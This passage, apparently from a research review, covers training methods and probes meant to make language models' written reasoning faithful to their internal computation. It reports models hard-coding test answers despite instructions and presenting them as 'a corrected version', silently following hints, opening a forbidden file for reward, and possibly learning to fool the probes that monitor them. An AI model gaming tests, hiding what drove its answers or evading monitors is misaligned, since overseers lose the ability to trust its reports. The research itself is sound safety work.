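The average relative gain is 25.5 percent. GRPO usually helped less, and on multiplication it lowered Llama's score to 0.521. On the first two tasks, no method lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The MMLU accuracy figures come from questions without hints, so they don't measure whether training made a model more likely to follow a wrong hint.

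To check whether agreement itself mattered, the researchers ran DPO again with each part of the reward alone. Rewarding only accuracy left the score near or below its starting value, so the gains probably don't come from extra training in general. This also partly addresses the concern about addition, since rewarding correct products didn't raise the score by itself. Rewarding only agreement raised the score on all three tasks. It lowered accuracy on facts and hints but raised it on multiplication, presumably because a model that adds its partial products is right more often than one that recalls the product.

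Gains on some tasks also carried over to others. In Qwen and Gemma, training on two-hop facts raised the score on hints by 0.09 to 0.17, and training on hints raised the score on facts by 0.09 to 0.10. Training on multiplication raised the other two scores by at most 0.03, and training on facts or hints hardly affected the multiplication score. Hong and colleagues suggest that facts and hints both require honest reporting, while multiplication requires the model to follow its own steps.

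### Which label moved

Hong and colleagues compared each response's labels before and after training to distinguish changes in reasoning from changes in reporting. They count a change in the internal label to match the text label as a change in reasoning, and a change in the text label to match the internal one as a change in reporting.

They give these shifts for Qwen3-8B trained with DPO. In multiplication, the most common one affected 7.6 percent of problems. On these, the text had always shown proper long multiplication, and now the sum followed from it too. Since 23.6 percent of problems had this mismatch at the start, training fixed roughly a third of them. On the other two tasks, the most common shift was in the text label, which went from 1 to 0 while the internal label stayed at 0. It affected 8.2 percent of the hinted questions and 21.0 percent of the two-hop questions. (A shift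 of 21 points would by itself have raised the two-hop score to about 0.68, but DPO raised it only to 0.549, so many other responses presumably moved the opposite way.)

A label might move because the model has learned to satisfy the probe, so the researchers also measured how often tampering changed the output for responses whose labels had moved toward agreement. The figures are averages over the three models.

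| Task | Intervention | Outputs changed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Replace the partial products with wrong values | 29.0% | 72.0% |
| Two-hop facts | Replace the bridge's activation with that of another entity | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Hinted MMLU | Remove the hint | 59.5% | 62.7% |

The researchers conclude that the models came to rely on their written arithmetic, but that on the other tasks they computed their answers much as before and described the process better.

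The multiplication result is stronger than the result on facts and hints, although the jump from 29 to 72 percent exaggerates it. The internal label is based on changing partial products, either directly or through a probe trained on the outcome. (The paper's main text describes a probe, but its appendix refers to the same starting figures as results of the corruption test itself.) If researchers select problems where this label went from 0 to 1 and then change the partial products again, the rate almost has to rise. On facts and hints, they mostly selected responses where only the text label had changed, which gave no such reason to expect a rise. Part of the contrast between the tasks therefore comes from how the examples were selected. Across the whole test set, where selection isn't a problem, the pattern was the same but the changes were smaller. That pattern, the higher accuracy and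 the failure of the accuracy-only reward together make a real change in reasoning likely.

It is less clear what the models did before training. When a sum ignores a changed partial product, Hong and colleagues describe it as recalled, but the model can still see both factors in the prompt and may have silently recalculated the partial product. Hong and colleagues also did not check whether a model that now adds its written numbers still has the product ready at the colon. The result fits all three hypotheses in the previous section: the early answer has lost influence, it no longer forms, or it was never there.

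### Doubts about the reporting changes

When the text names a wrong bridge on a two-hop question, the researchers check whether the probe finds the same wrong bridge in the activations. If it does, they set both labels to 0 and treat the response as faithful but wrong. If it doesn't, they set only the text label to 1. The internal label stays at 0 in both cases because it depends only on whether the probe finds the correct bridge. The labels can then come to agree either because the model starts writing the name already in its activations or because its activations start to contain the name it writes. Only the first is a change in reporting, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

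Some individual cases are convincing. Before training, when Llama was asked which stock exchange lists the developer of the game Plane Crazy, it named PopCap Games as the developer, while the probe found the correct one, InnerWorkings. After training, Llama named InnerWorkings, though it answered NASDAQ both times.

The intervention rates on this task are hard to reconcile with the probe's results. The most common mismatch was a bridge that appeared in the text but that the probe couldn't find in the activations. Yet before training, replacing the bridge's activation changed 61 percent of the selected outputs. Either the probe missed many bridges that the models were using, or the replacement disrupts the output whether or not the model was using the bridge. Hong and colleagues don't give a baseline with an unrelated activation, which would help to settle this.

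The main change in how Qwen handled hints was that it stopped acknowledging those that hadn't influenced its answer. The judge also counts rejecting a hint as acknowledging it, so some of the remarks Qwen dropped may have been true, like the one about the lemons. Dropping them raises the score but leaves readers knowing less about what the model considered.

In one of the researchers' own examples, too, training seems to have changed the model's answer as well as what it reports. The question is which problem is most characteristic of preschoolers learning forward rolls, and the user suggests (D), using the hands to cushion the head. Before training, Llama ignored the suggestion and sensibly chose (C), losing the curl. After training with GRPO, it wrote that losing the curl was the most characteristic problem, but then chose the wrong answer, (D), and stated that it did so because of the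 user's suggestion. This is a single response sampled with some randomness, so it may be unusual.

### How accurate the labels are

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the accuracy of their tools. On new examples from the original models, their probes were right 83 to 91 percent of the time. In multiplication, a probe might only detect whether the model knows the product, so they compared responses that followed the partial products to a wrong answer with responses that ignored them and got the right one. For Qwen, the average probe score was 0.585 for the first group and 0.340 for the second, so the probe detects more than correctness. For Gemma, the averages were 0.595 and 0.496, a much weaker separation.

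They also scored the trained models with a second tool for each task, and the score rose in all 27 combinations of model, task and method. For multiplication, the tool measured how much the model attends to the partial products while writing the sum. For two-hop questions, it was the tuned lens, which decodes middle layers into words. For hints, it checked whether the answer had switched to the suggested option. The researchers point out that this last check isn't independent, because it is close to the label they used to train the probe.

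The other two tools provide less evidence than their agreement rates suggest. For Qwen, the attention measure agreed with the corruption test on 65 percent of multiplication problems, but a tool that always reported real addition would have agreed on 66 percent. On two-hop questions, the tuned lens agreed with Qwen's probe 92 percent of the time, but a tool that always reported "no bridge" would have agreed 89 percent of the time. The tools can also give conflicting results, as when GRPO lowered Llama's multiplication score on the main measure but raised it on the attention measure.

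### Training against a probe

Using a probe as a reward also risks making the probe unreliable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model could learn to shift the activations the probe reads while solving the problem exactly as before.

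How likely this is depends on how the probe enters the training. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for response $y$, read from the model in training, and let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$ in answer to $x$. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

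Following the first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. Following the second changes the activations for a given response, so the score can rise even if the text stays the same.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle. The model had to reach a target number that was also stored in a file it had been told not to open. When they rewarded only correct solutions, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent. When they also lowered the reward by the score of a probe that detects the forbidden action, the model almost entirely stopped opening the file in every version of this training.

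When training used both parts of the gradient, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. With only the first part, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model reached at least 0.97 in both cases, so the information was still there in a slightly different form.

Fel and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. When they used both parts of the gradient, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training updates, while a new probe reached about 0.85. After 400 updates, one model's original probe had an AUC of 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

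Hong and colleagues used only the safer part. Their reward depends on whether two labels match, which provides no gradient through the activations. With rejection sampling and DPO, the model also learns only from a fixed set of responses that the original model wrote, so it can't gradually discover what fools the probe. Wehner and Fritz used DPO in a similar way to make a 1-billion-parameter model less toxic. The probe that had chosen the preferred responses still had an AUC of 0.977 afterward, and newly fitted ones averaged 0.926. (They ran it with only one random seed.)

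It therefore seems unlikely that the probes failed completely, but a smaller loss of accuracy could still matter. The probe in the number puzzle lost about ten points of accuracy even as a plain reward, and Hong and colleagues base their account of multiplication on a shift in 7.6 percent of problems. They state that they kept the attention heads and the cut-off from the original model, and they don't mention refitting their linear probes after training. Their appendix shows that a fixed probe can become less accurate even when the model's weights stay the same. When they turned on Qwen's thinking mode, the hint probe's macro F1 fell from 0.920 to 0.775. A new probe trained for that mode reached 0.894.

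*Drop the Act* measures how often a model keeps writing after its answer is settled, and it also checks that measure. On programming problems, the frozen probe flagged 26.7 percent of responses from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 7.6 percent from the model trained with the probe. A new probe fitted to the updated model flagged 29.0 and 6.9 percent. A separate language model that never saw the probe scores rated 49 percent of the ordinary model's responses as faithful and 73 percent of the probe-trained model's.

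*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reduce made-up facts, and its reward probe also reads a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, though it can still learn to write text that the frozen copy represents differently.

A model's answers can also change greatly while a probe fitted earlier keeps working. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. When this reward was high enough, the model learned to give that answer for nearly every statement, but on the simpler version of the task, a linear probe fitted before the training could still read whether the statement was derivable. They didn't reward the model for its probe readings,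 so the result is little evidence about whether models learn to game probes. It does show that reinforcement learning can change what a model reports and leave the underlying information in place, which is what Hong and colleagues believe happened with facts and hints.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

All of these tasks take two or three steps, and the main experiments cover only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues expect longer problems to be harder to train on. One chain of thought may draw on several abilities at once, and training a model to report facts honestly could conflict with training it to follow its own arithmetic.

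They measured one larger model, Qwen3-14B, on multiplication but did not train it. It was more accurate than the 8B version (80.5 against 76.3 percent), but its score was lower (0.524 against 0.590). When a partial product was changed, its sum changed to match on 46 percent of problems, compared with 66 percent for the smaller model. These results would be expected if larger models more often have the product available without the written steps, but they come from one model on one task.

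They also tried hinted MMLU on models that write a long thinking trace before answering. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B followed hints less often, but its score fell from 0.586 to 0.352. The trace discussed the hint in about two thirds of responses, including many where the probe found no influence. When the hint drove the answer, the trace and answer together acknowledged it more than 90 percent of the time, while the final answer alone did so only 24 to 41 percent of the time. Much of the low score therefore comes from the lenient judge, which counts a hint as used even when the model considered and dismissed it.

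Training in thinking mode had smaller effects. Rejection sampling raised Qwen's score by 0.050 and DPO raised it by 0.043, each in a single training run. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, only rejection sampling had an effect distinguishable from zero, and that gain of 0.078 disappeared when the judge read only the final answer. Rejection sampling also got that model to finish more of its responses, increasing the number of test questions on which it gave an answer letter from about 320 of 600 to more than 550.

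## Training that weakens the direct path from question to answer

A probe can become less reliable when training rewards a model for what the probe measures. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* avoids this problem by keeping an ordinary reward, such as a point for a correct answer, and changing how the model learns from it. Jia, Benton and Easley want the question to affect the answer through the written reasoning, so they make it harder for training to strengthen the direct path from question to answer.

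The researchers train with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Hong and colleagues also used. After the responses receive their rewards, the update begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes the finished responses again to compute the probability of each token. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the better responses more probable. The four methods change only this update, so the model can still attend to the whole question while it writes a response.

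### Four ways to change the update

The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the question in the forward pass. Let $z_{ij}$ be the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and let $A$ and $P$ be the tokens of the answer and the prompt. The method sets

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \qquad \text{for } i \in A,\ j \in P$$

The softmax gives a score of $-\infty$ a weight of zero. If an answer token would normally give 60 percent of its attention to a question token and 20 percent to each of two reasoning tokens, setting the question token's score to $-\infty$ gives the reasoning tokens 50 percent each. The update therefore mostly teaches the model to get its answer from the reasoning. A drawback is that the model could attend to the question when it wrote the response, so the probabilities in the update don't match the ones it used when writing.

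The gradient mask avoids this mismatch by leaving the forward pass alone and blocking only the backward pass:

$$\tilde z_{ij} = \mathrm{sg}(G_{ij}z_{ij}) + (1-G_{ij})\,z_{ij}$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is 1 for attention from the answer to the question and 0 for everything else. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, leaves a number's value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The model can still use the direct path as much as before, but the update doesn't directly reinforce it.

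With the CoT gradient, only the reasoning tokens directly shape the weights. If $X$ holds the activations entering a layer, and $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and offsets, the output is

$$Y = (X\odot m)\,W + (X\odot(1-m))\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b$$

where $m$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for all others. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, and the inputs are 1 for a question token, 3 for a reasoning token and 4 for an answer token. The outputs are 2, 6 and 8, as they would be without the method. If the loss is equally sensitive to all three outputs, the ordinary gradient for the weight is proportional to 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, while the CoT gradient is proportional to 3.

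The fourth method, FACT, perturbs the model's representation of the question. It computes

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}\big)\Big|_{\delta=0}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}$ is the loss used in the update and $\delta$ is a change to the activations at the prompt tokens. Every number in those activations moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction makes the loss worse. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, a value of 0.30 becomes either 0.35 or 0.25. The model then learns from the response with its view of the question distorted, which should discourage it from relying on fine details of the question. FACT is less precisely aimed at the direct route than the masks are, because the reasoning tokens also attend to the distorted question.

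All four methods still let the model pass information from the question to the answer through the activations at the reasoning tokens, whether or not the words express it. They also put little pressure on the model to stop forming an early answer. The colon is part of the prompt, so with the CoT gradient, the computation there doesn't contribute directly to the update, and training can't directly strengthen or remove an early answer there.

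### Three experiments with the same reward

Jia, Benton and Easley first trained Gemma 3 1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a number that "a Stanford professor guessed". The number was right 75 percent of the time, so a model could get 75 percent of the reward by always copying it.

They then trained the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 to repair faulty programs. The prompt included some tests, and the reward depended on passing them. A model could earn the reward without fixing anything by writing a lookup table of the expected output for each test input. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the program really worked.

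In the last experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems to see whether the effects carried over. They compared only ordinary training and the CoT gradient, because responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long and the two masks don't work with the fast attention software needed at that length.

The paper presents most of its results as curves over training and gives few exact numbers. The table compares the new methods with ordinary GRPO.

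| Experiment | Text | Attribution | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with hints | All four methods made the reasoning contain the hinted number more often | Moved toward the reasoning, most clearly with the CoT gradient | Overall accuracy, near 75% for most methods |
| Code repair | Lookup tables appeared in the reasoning much more often, except with the gradient mask | Moved toward the reasoning, except with the gradient mask | Nearly all visible tests passed; about 32% of hidden tests passed in the 4B model |
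| Maths, tested with wrong hints | Responses that followed a hint revealed it more often | Moved toward the reasoning | Accuracy without hints; how often the model followed wrong hints |

In the arithmetic experiment, ordinary training made the model follow wrong hints increasingly often, while its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. The new methods made the number appear more often, but this is weak evidence of honest reporting. Most hints are right, so a model that solves the problem itself will usually write the hinted number. It can also write the number without saying it came from the professor.

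The researchers therefore changed the hinted number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the answer probabilities. They combined the two shifts, $K_C$ for the reasoning and $K_P$ for the prompt, into one score:

$$\frac{|K_C|-|K_P|}{|K_C|+|K_P|}$$

If changing the reasoning shifts the answer by 0.6 and changing the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative as the prompt gained influence relative to the reasoning. With the CoT gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero, and with FACT it improved less consistently. This partly repeats the earlier finding, because researchers can't change a number in the reasoning if it isn't there. One would also expect a positive score if the model took the professor's number at once, wrote it down and copied it into the answer.

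There is better evidence that the model trained with the CoT gradient reasons differently. When the hint was wrong, it solved clearly more problems than the ordinary model or the models trained with the other methods, so it must have ignored the hint more often. It may have worked the problems out in writing instead, but the result doesn't show what it had computed by the end of the prompt.

In code repair, the models still cheated but disclosed it more often. The researchers counted a lookup table as disclosed if code for one also appeared in the reasoning. This almost never happened with ordinary training, but with the CoT gradient, a language model acting as judge found disclosure in nearly all cases of cheating. In one example, the task was to fix a program that checks whether a small grid occurs inside a larger one, and the prompt said not to hard-code the tests. All four models shown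 hard-coded them anyway. The ordinarily trained model's reasoning contained only general remarks about unhandled inputs. The other three wrote the lookup table in their reasoning but introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program.

That example shows how a model can improve on all of the paper's main measures by drafting its answer in the reasoning. Another model can then predict the answer from the reasoning, and more of the gradient falls on the reasoning because the answer copies it. This also helps readers, who can now see the cheating. But the reasoning doesn't show why the model chose a lookup table, or whether it had chosen one before it began to write.

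The maths experiment comes closest to changing only what the model reports. Both versions of Qwen followed wrong hints about equally often. Among the responses that followed a hint, ordinary training reduced the share that revealed it, whether judged by explicit acknowledgement or by a looser standard. With the CoT gradient, the share that explicitly acknowledged the hint held steady, and the share that met the looser standard rose to about 90 percent. The gradient also moved toward the reasoning, including in the responses that followed a hint. Jia, Benton and Easley take this as evidence that the information took a different route. It may have, but the hint still affected the answer as often as before, and the new route could begin with an answer the model had taken from the hint before it started reasoning.

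### Predicting the answer from the reasoning alone

A stricter approach is to remove the question before the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, let a model read a question and write its reasoning, then have the same model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Because the model processes the reasoning again without the question, it can't use activations left over from reading it, and any information from the question has to come through the written reasoning.

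The reward is high when the reasoning makes the correct answer $a$ more probable than the original model's reasoning did:

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid c) - \ln \pi'(a\mid c')$$

Here $c$ is the new reasoning and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability from the model in training, while $c'$ and $\pi'$ come from the original model. If the correct answer's probability is 0.8 with the new reasoning and 0.2 with the old, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The researchers also follow the gradient of the reward itself, so the model learns both to write more useful reasoning and to answer better from it. A penalty keeps the text close to what the original model would write, to discourage hidden codes.

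For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could see the question when answering. They then damaged the reasoning of both versions by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end. The last column of the table shows how many more points of accuracy the version that couldn't see the question lost than the version that could.

| Task | Before training | Trained to answer from reasoning alone | Trained with the question in view | Extra loss from damaged reasoning |
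|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |

Removing the question reduces accuracy only slightly, except on GSM8K and MMLU. The gains over the original model are harder to interpret, because the original model scored 21.4 percent on MMLU, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Training therefore probably consisted partly of teaching the model to give a usable answer in this format.

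The damage test is also limited because each version answered under the conditions it was trained for. When the reasoning is damaged, one version can still use the question, while the other has only the damaged reasoning. The first should therefore do better even if both learned to use reasoning in the same way. Giving both versions the question, or neither, would be a fairer test of what training changed.

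Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning about the sums of 15 numbers seems to have changed with training. Before training, the model listed the numbers and stated a wrong total. Afterward, it added them one at a time, with lines such as "calculate 6 + 89 = 95". A model is unlikely to have computed a sum like this before it starts writing, and the studies of multi-step arithmetic found that such results form during the reasoning. But the version that had access to the question did almost as well, so the bottleneck may not have caused the change.

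Science questions are different because the model may be able to recall the answer. On ARC-Challenge, the model had 50 tokens for its reasoning, more than enough to state a known answer and a reason for it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute the answer while reading the question and then write post-hoc reasoning, but they think the length limit and the penalty make this unlikely. Neither seems much of an obstacle on an easy question, since a short explanation of a known answer is ordinary text.

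Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also helped other models predict the answer, including the much older and smaller GPT-2. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the reasoning. It doesn't rule out that Llama computed the answer before reasoning, because any model can use an answer that the reasoning states in plain words.

### The same early answer with a much better score

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) later combined training with an attention mask in *CASE*. They fine-tuned models on examples where the answer should follow the reasoning even if the question points elsewhere. In some, the reasoning led to a wrong answer and the model had to give that answer. In others, the researchers added a misleading hint to the question or removed the question, without changing the target answer. After training, they blocked the model from attending to the question whenever it wrote an answer.

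Wang and colleagues tested the mask on Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. The table gives their results on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions. The truncation score, introduced by Lanham and colleagues, is higher when the answer depends more on having the full reasoning.

| Version | Answers changed when dots replace the reasoning | Truncation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.2% | 0.029 | 92.2% |
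| Fine-tuning only | 7.8% | 0.037 | 94.6% |
| Mask only | 61.0% | 0.266 | 93.4% |
| Both | 63.6% | 0.281 | 94.4% |

The mask alone raises the truncation score about ninefold, but it can't have changed anything at the colon. The weights are the same, and the mask takes effect only when the model writes its answer, after it has processed the prompt and written its reasoning exactly as it would without the mask. A probe could therefore read any early answer as easily as in the original model. The original model probably did have many of its answers early, since it could give nearly all of them without the reasoning.

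This shows that the answer's measured dependence on the reasoning can rise a lot without any change in the early answer. The shifts in attribution that Jia, Benton and Easley found could also occur without such a change. Training may still have a different effect from the mask, since it changes weights that the model uses at every position.

Wang and colleagues say that their mask doesn't remove information about the question from the activations at the reasoning tokens. It also leaves the answer options visible on multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies found that activations near an option can indicate whether it is correct, so the model may still have a fairly direct route to an early answer. Such a route could help explain why 39 percent of answers stayed the same when the model had only dots for reasoning, although some would have matched by chance.

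They also compared the mask with deleting the question before the model answers, as Viteri and colleagues do, and report that the mask works better. On ARC-Easy, the truncation score was 0.281 with the mask and 0.066 with the question deleted. Oddly, replacing the question with a different one while keeping the reasoning fixed changed 20 percent of answers in the version that supposedly answered without the question, compared with 0.2 percent with the mask. Perhaps the test restored part of the question, in which case the scores don't show how well deletion works.

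### The probe that would decide it

Researchers could test whether changing the update affects early answers by running the before-and-after experiment described earlier. They would train one copy of a model with a changed update and a control copy with ordinary GRPO. Jia, Benton and Easley have trained such pairs and released their code.

Qwen 2.5 7B would be a convenient choice because Cox and colleagues have already used probes to predict an instruction-tuned version's answers on the anachronism task almost perfectly. If a new probe at the colon still predicted these answers equally well in both trained copies, and swapping the activation there flipped equally many of them, the CoT gradient would have left the early answer and its influence intact, even if the final answer now depended more on the text. If the new probe did much worse only in the copy trained with the CoT gradient, that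 would be evidence that training had weakened the early answer itself.

Finding no difference could also mean that training on maths has little effect on questions about anachronisms. Researchers should also probe maths problems with wrong hints, where Jia, Benton and Easley found that the text and the attribution had changed. The probe should predict whether the model will follow the hint, not just detect the hinted number.

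None of these papers reports a probe of the final answer at the colon, and no later study seems to have filled the gap.

An experiment in the opposite direction illustrates why the control matters. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints silently. The trained model got 98 percent of questions right with hints and 38 percent without, and never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. They then applied transcoders trained on the original model to the new one. The activations that the transcoders could no longer reconstruct were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. But the pattern of reconstruction errors was nearly the same for right and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and the part specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change. Most of the change inside the model could have come from harmless effects of training, such as a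 new answer format.

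## What other post-training does to the same internal measurements

Almost any training changes a model's activations, so a change after faithfulness training may have nothing to do with faithfulness. To tell whether it does, researchers need to know how much the same measurements change after ordinary post-training, the training a model gets once it has learned to predict text.

Some kinds of post-training change a model's activations much more than others. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as their base models. The average cosine similarity between matching activations was at least 0.9998, and the AUC of a probe fitted to the base model changed by at most 0.002. For distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, the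 average cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. If a probe still works after reinforcement learning alone, that is therefore little evidence that it would work after training that changes the activations more.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports a larger change from reinforcement learning. After GRPO, the difference between reasoning and factual recall was still readable, but the direction that encodes it had moved. The old and new directions had an average cosine of about 0.45. A probe refitted after training would not detect this change.

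The probe's position also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted probes for a text's authorship to base models and applied them to post-trained versions. The probes worked nearly as well on the text's own tokens. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, post-training had changed how the information was represented. In four of the six model families, even probes fitted to the post-trained model detected authorship less well there on at least one set of texts. The colon before the reasoning is also a last position, so a weaker probe there could be a side effect of ordinary post-training.

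### Carries before and after reinforcement learning

Niall Dalton followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through three stages of post-training in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The model's developers published a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically, and none of them aimed at faithfulness.

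Dalton had the checkpoints add numbers of two, four or six digits. In 47 + 38, for example, the units add up to 15, so the model must write 5 and carry 1 into the tens. Carries are convenient to study because their correct values are always known, and a model can either write them down or track them internally. Dalton fitted new linear probes to the first and last checkpoints. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over all 32 layers.

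| Position | Probe predicts | Always guessing the most common value | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Carry into a column | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Last prompt token | Carry out of a column | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Last prompt token | Digit of the answer | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| Two-thirds through the reasoning | Carry into a column | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
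| Two-thirds through the reasoning | Carry out of a column | 54.8 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| Two-thirds through the reasoning | Digit of the answer | 25.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 |

The two checkpoints look very similar. Before the reasoning, the probes could decode carries moderately well in both. That doesn't prove that either checkpoint had computed the carries. A column produces a carry when its digits add up to at least 10, and a linear probe could itself approximate this rule if the activations contain the digits.

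The digits of the answer are the closest thing here to an early final answer, and the probes did worse on them than constant guessing. Yet when Dalton made the checkpoints answer 100 two- and four-digit problems without reasoning, they got 99 and 98 percent right. The probes may have had too few examples, since each trained on at most 192 problems. The model may also work out each digit only as it writes it. It could then answer easily without reasoning and still not have the answer at the last prompt token, so high accuracy without reasoning would be weaker evidence of an early answer than it seems.

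### Attempts to change a carry

Dalton then tried to make the checkpoints continue as if a carry had the opposite value. In the test problems, this should change only one digit of the answer, so merely disrupting the sum didn't count as success.

The first attempt moved the activation at one token and layer along the probe's direction, to the value typical of the opposite carry. This favoured the altered answer no more than pushing in random directions did. The second used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the first checkpoint and 12.5 percent for the last. In the third, Dalton replaced the activations of the eight tokens before the calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry. This never produced the predicted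 answer.

The models may still use the carries despite these failures. The information might be spread over more tokens or layers, or stored in a nonlinear form, and Dalton notes that the results can't show whether this is the case or the intervention was badly placed. In the second experiment, the worked solution also stated the carry in words, so the model could perhaps have read it again after the swap.

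Because the methods failed on both checkpoints, they can't show whether reinforcement learning changed how the model uses its carries. Even a difference between the checkpoints would need careful interpretation, because a model's sensitivity to steering can evidently change a lot during training that has nothing to do with faithfulness. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models could recall which attribute belonged to which name. Steering a 1.4-billion-parameter model toward the correct attribute repaired 9 of 324 errors early in pretraining and 239 of 298 errors somewhat later. They used the same relative strength each time, though not always the same layer.

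### Reasoning that works for other checkpoints

The written reasoning did change between Dalton's checkpoints. To test how well a checkpoint uses reasoning separately from how well it writes it, Dalton gave each checkpoint reasoning that another had written and had it complete the answer. The table covers the same 100 problems as the test without reasoning.

| Who wrote the reasoning | Its own answer was right | Accuracy when the fine-tuned checkpoint finishes | Accuracy when the reinforcement-learned checkpoint finishes |
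|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| Reinforcement-learned checkpoint | 97% | 95–96% across both readers | 95–96% across both readers |

In the second row, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 96 percent and the reinforcement-learned one 95 percent. Both did better with the later checkpoint's reasoning, and Dalton found no reliable difference in how they used it, so the improvement came from the reasoning text. Most of the improvement seems to come from the text being correct more often, since accuracy closely followed the share of texts that reached the right answer.

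On these problems, both checkpoints did better without reasoning. For ten problems that both could answer correctly without reasoning, the fine-tuned checkpoint had written reasoning with a wrong answer. Given that reasoning, the fine-tuned checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten, and the one trained with reinforcement learning repeated it on seven. This resembles what Cox and colleagues found with misleading reasoning about anachronisms.

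Reasoning helped more when six-digit problems were included. It raised the last checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 percent on problems where the model finished its response both with and without reasoning. The first checkpoint gained less, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Dalton also blocked attention to individual statements in the reasoning text and found mixed evidence that later checkpoints relied on the text more. In a fixed text, blocking a statement that applied a carry shifted later predictions more in the DPO and reinforcement-learned checkpoints than in the fine-tuned one. When the models wrote their own continuations, blocking two linked carry statements reduced accuracy from 92.9 to 57.1 percent in the fine-tuned checkpoint and from 92.9 to 53.6 percent in the reinforcement-learned one. Blocking two random statements reduced it to 89.3 and 78.6 percent.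 Accuracy was therefore 32.2 points lower with carries blocked than with random statements blocked in the fine-tuned checkpoint, and 25.0 points lower in the reinforcement-learned one. By this test, the fine-tuned checkpoint relied on its written carries at least as much.

### Tools fitted to the original model

Post-training can also make an interpretability tool misleading. Dalton applied a Jacobian lens fitted to the Olmo base model to the later checkpoints. Just before the reinforcement-learned checkpoint wrote a carry, the lens typically ranked the correct token about 50,000th when it used that checkpoint's own output layer. When it used the base model's output layer on the same activations, it typically ranked the correct token second. Just before the checkpoint wrote the column's result, the lens worked well with either output layer. A researcher who used only the checkpoint's own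 output layer might have concluded that training had erased the carry.

Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints without mentioning them, the reverse of faithfulness training. They looked at where transcoders fitted to the original model failed, and also found two transcoder features that were active on every prompt they tested in the trained model and on none in the original. They propose that these features are parts of a circuit for hiding hints. This interpretation has a similar problem, because features that are active on every prompt could equally reflect the new answer format.

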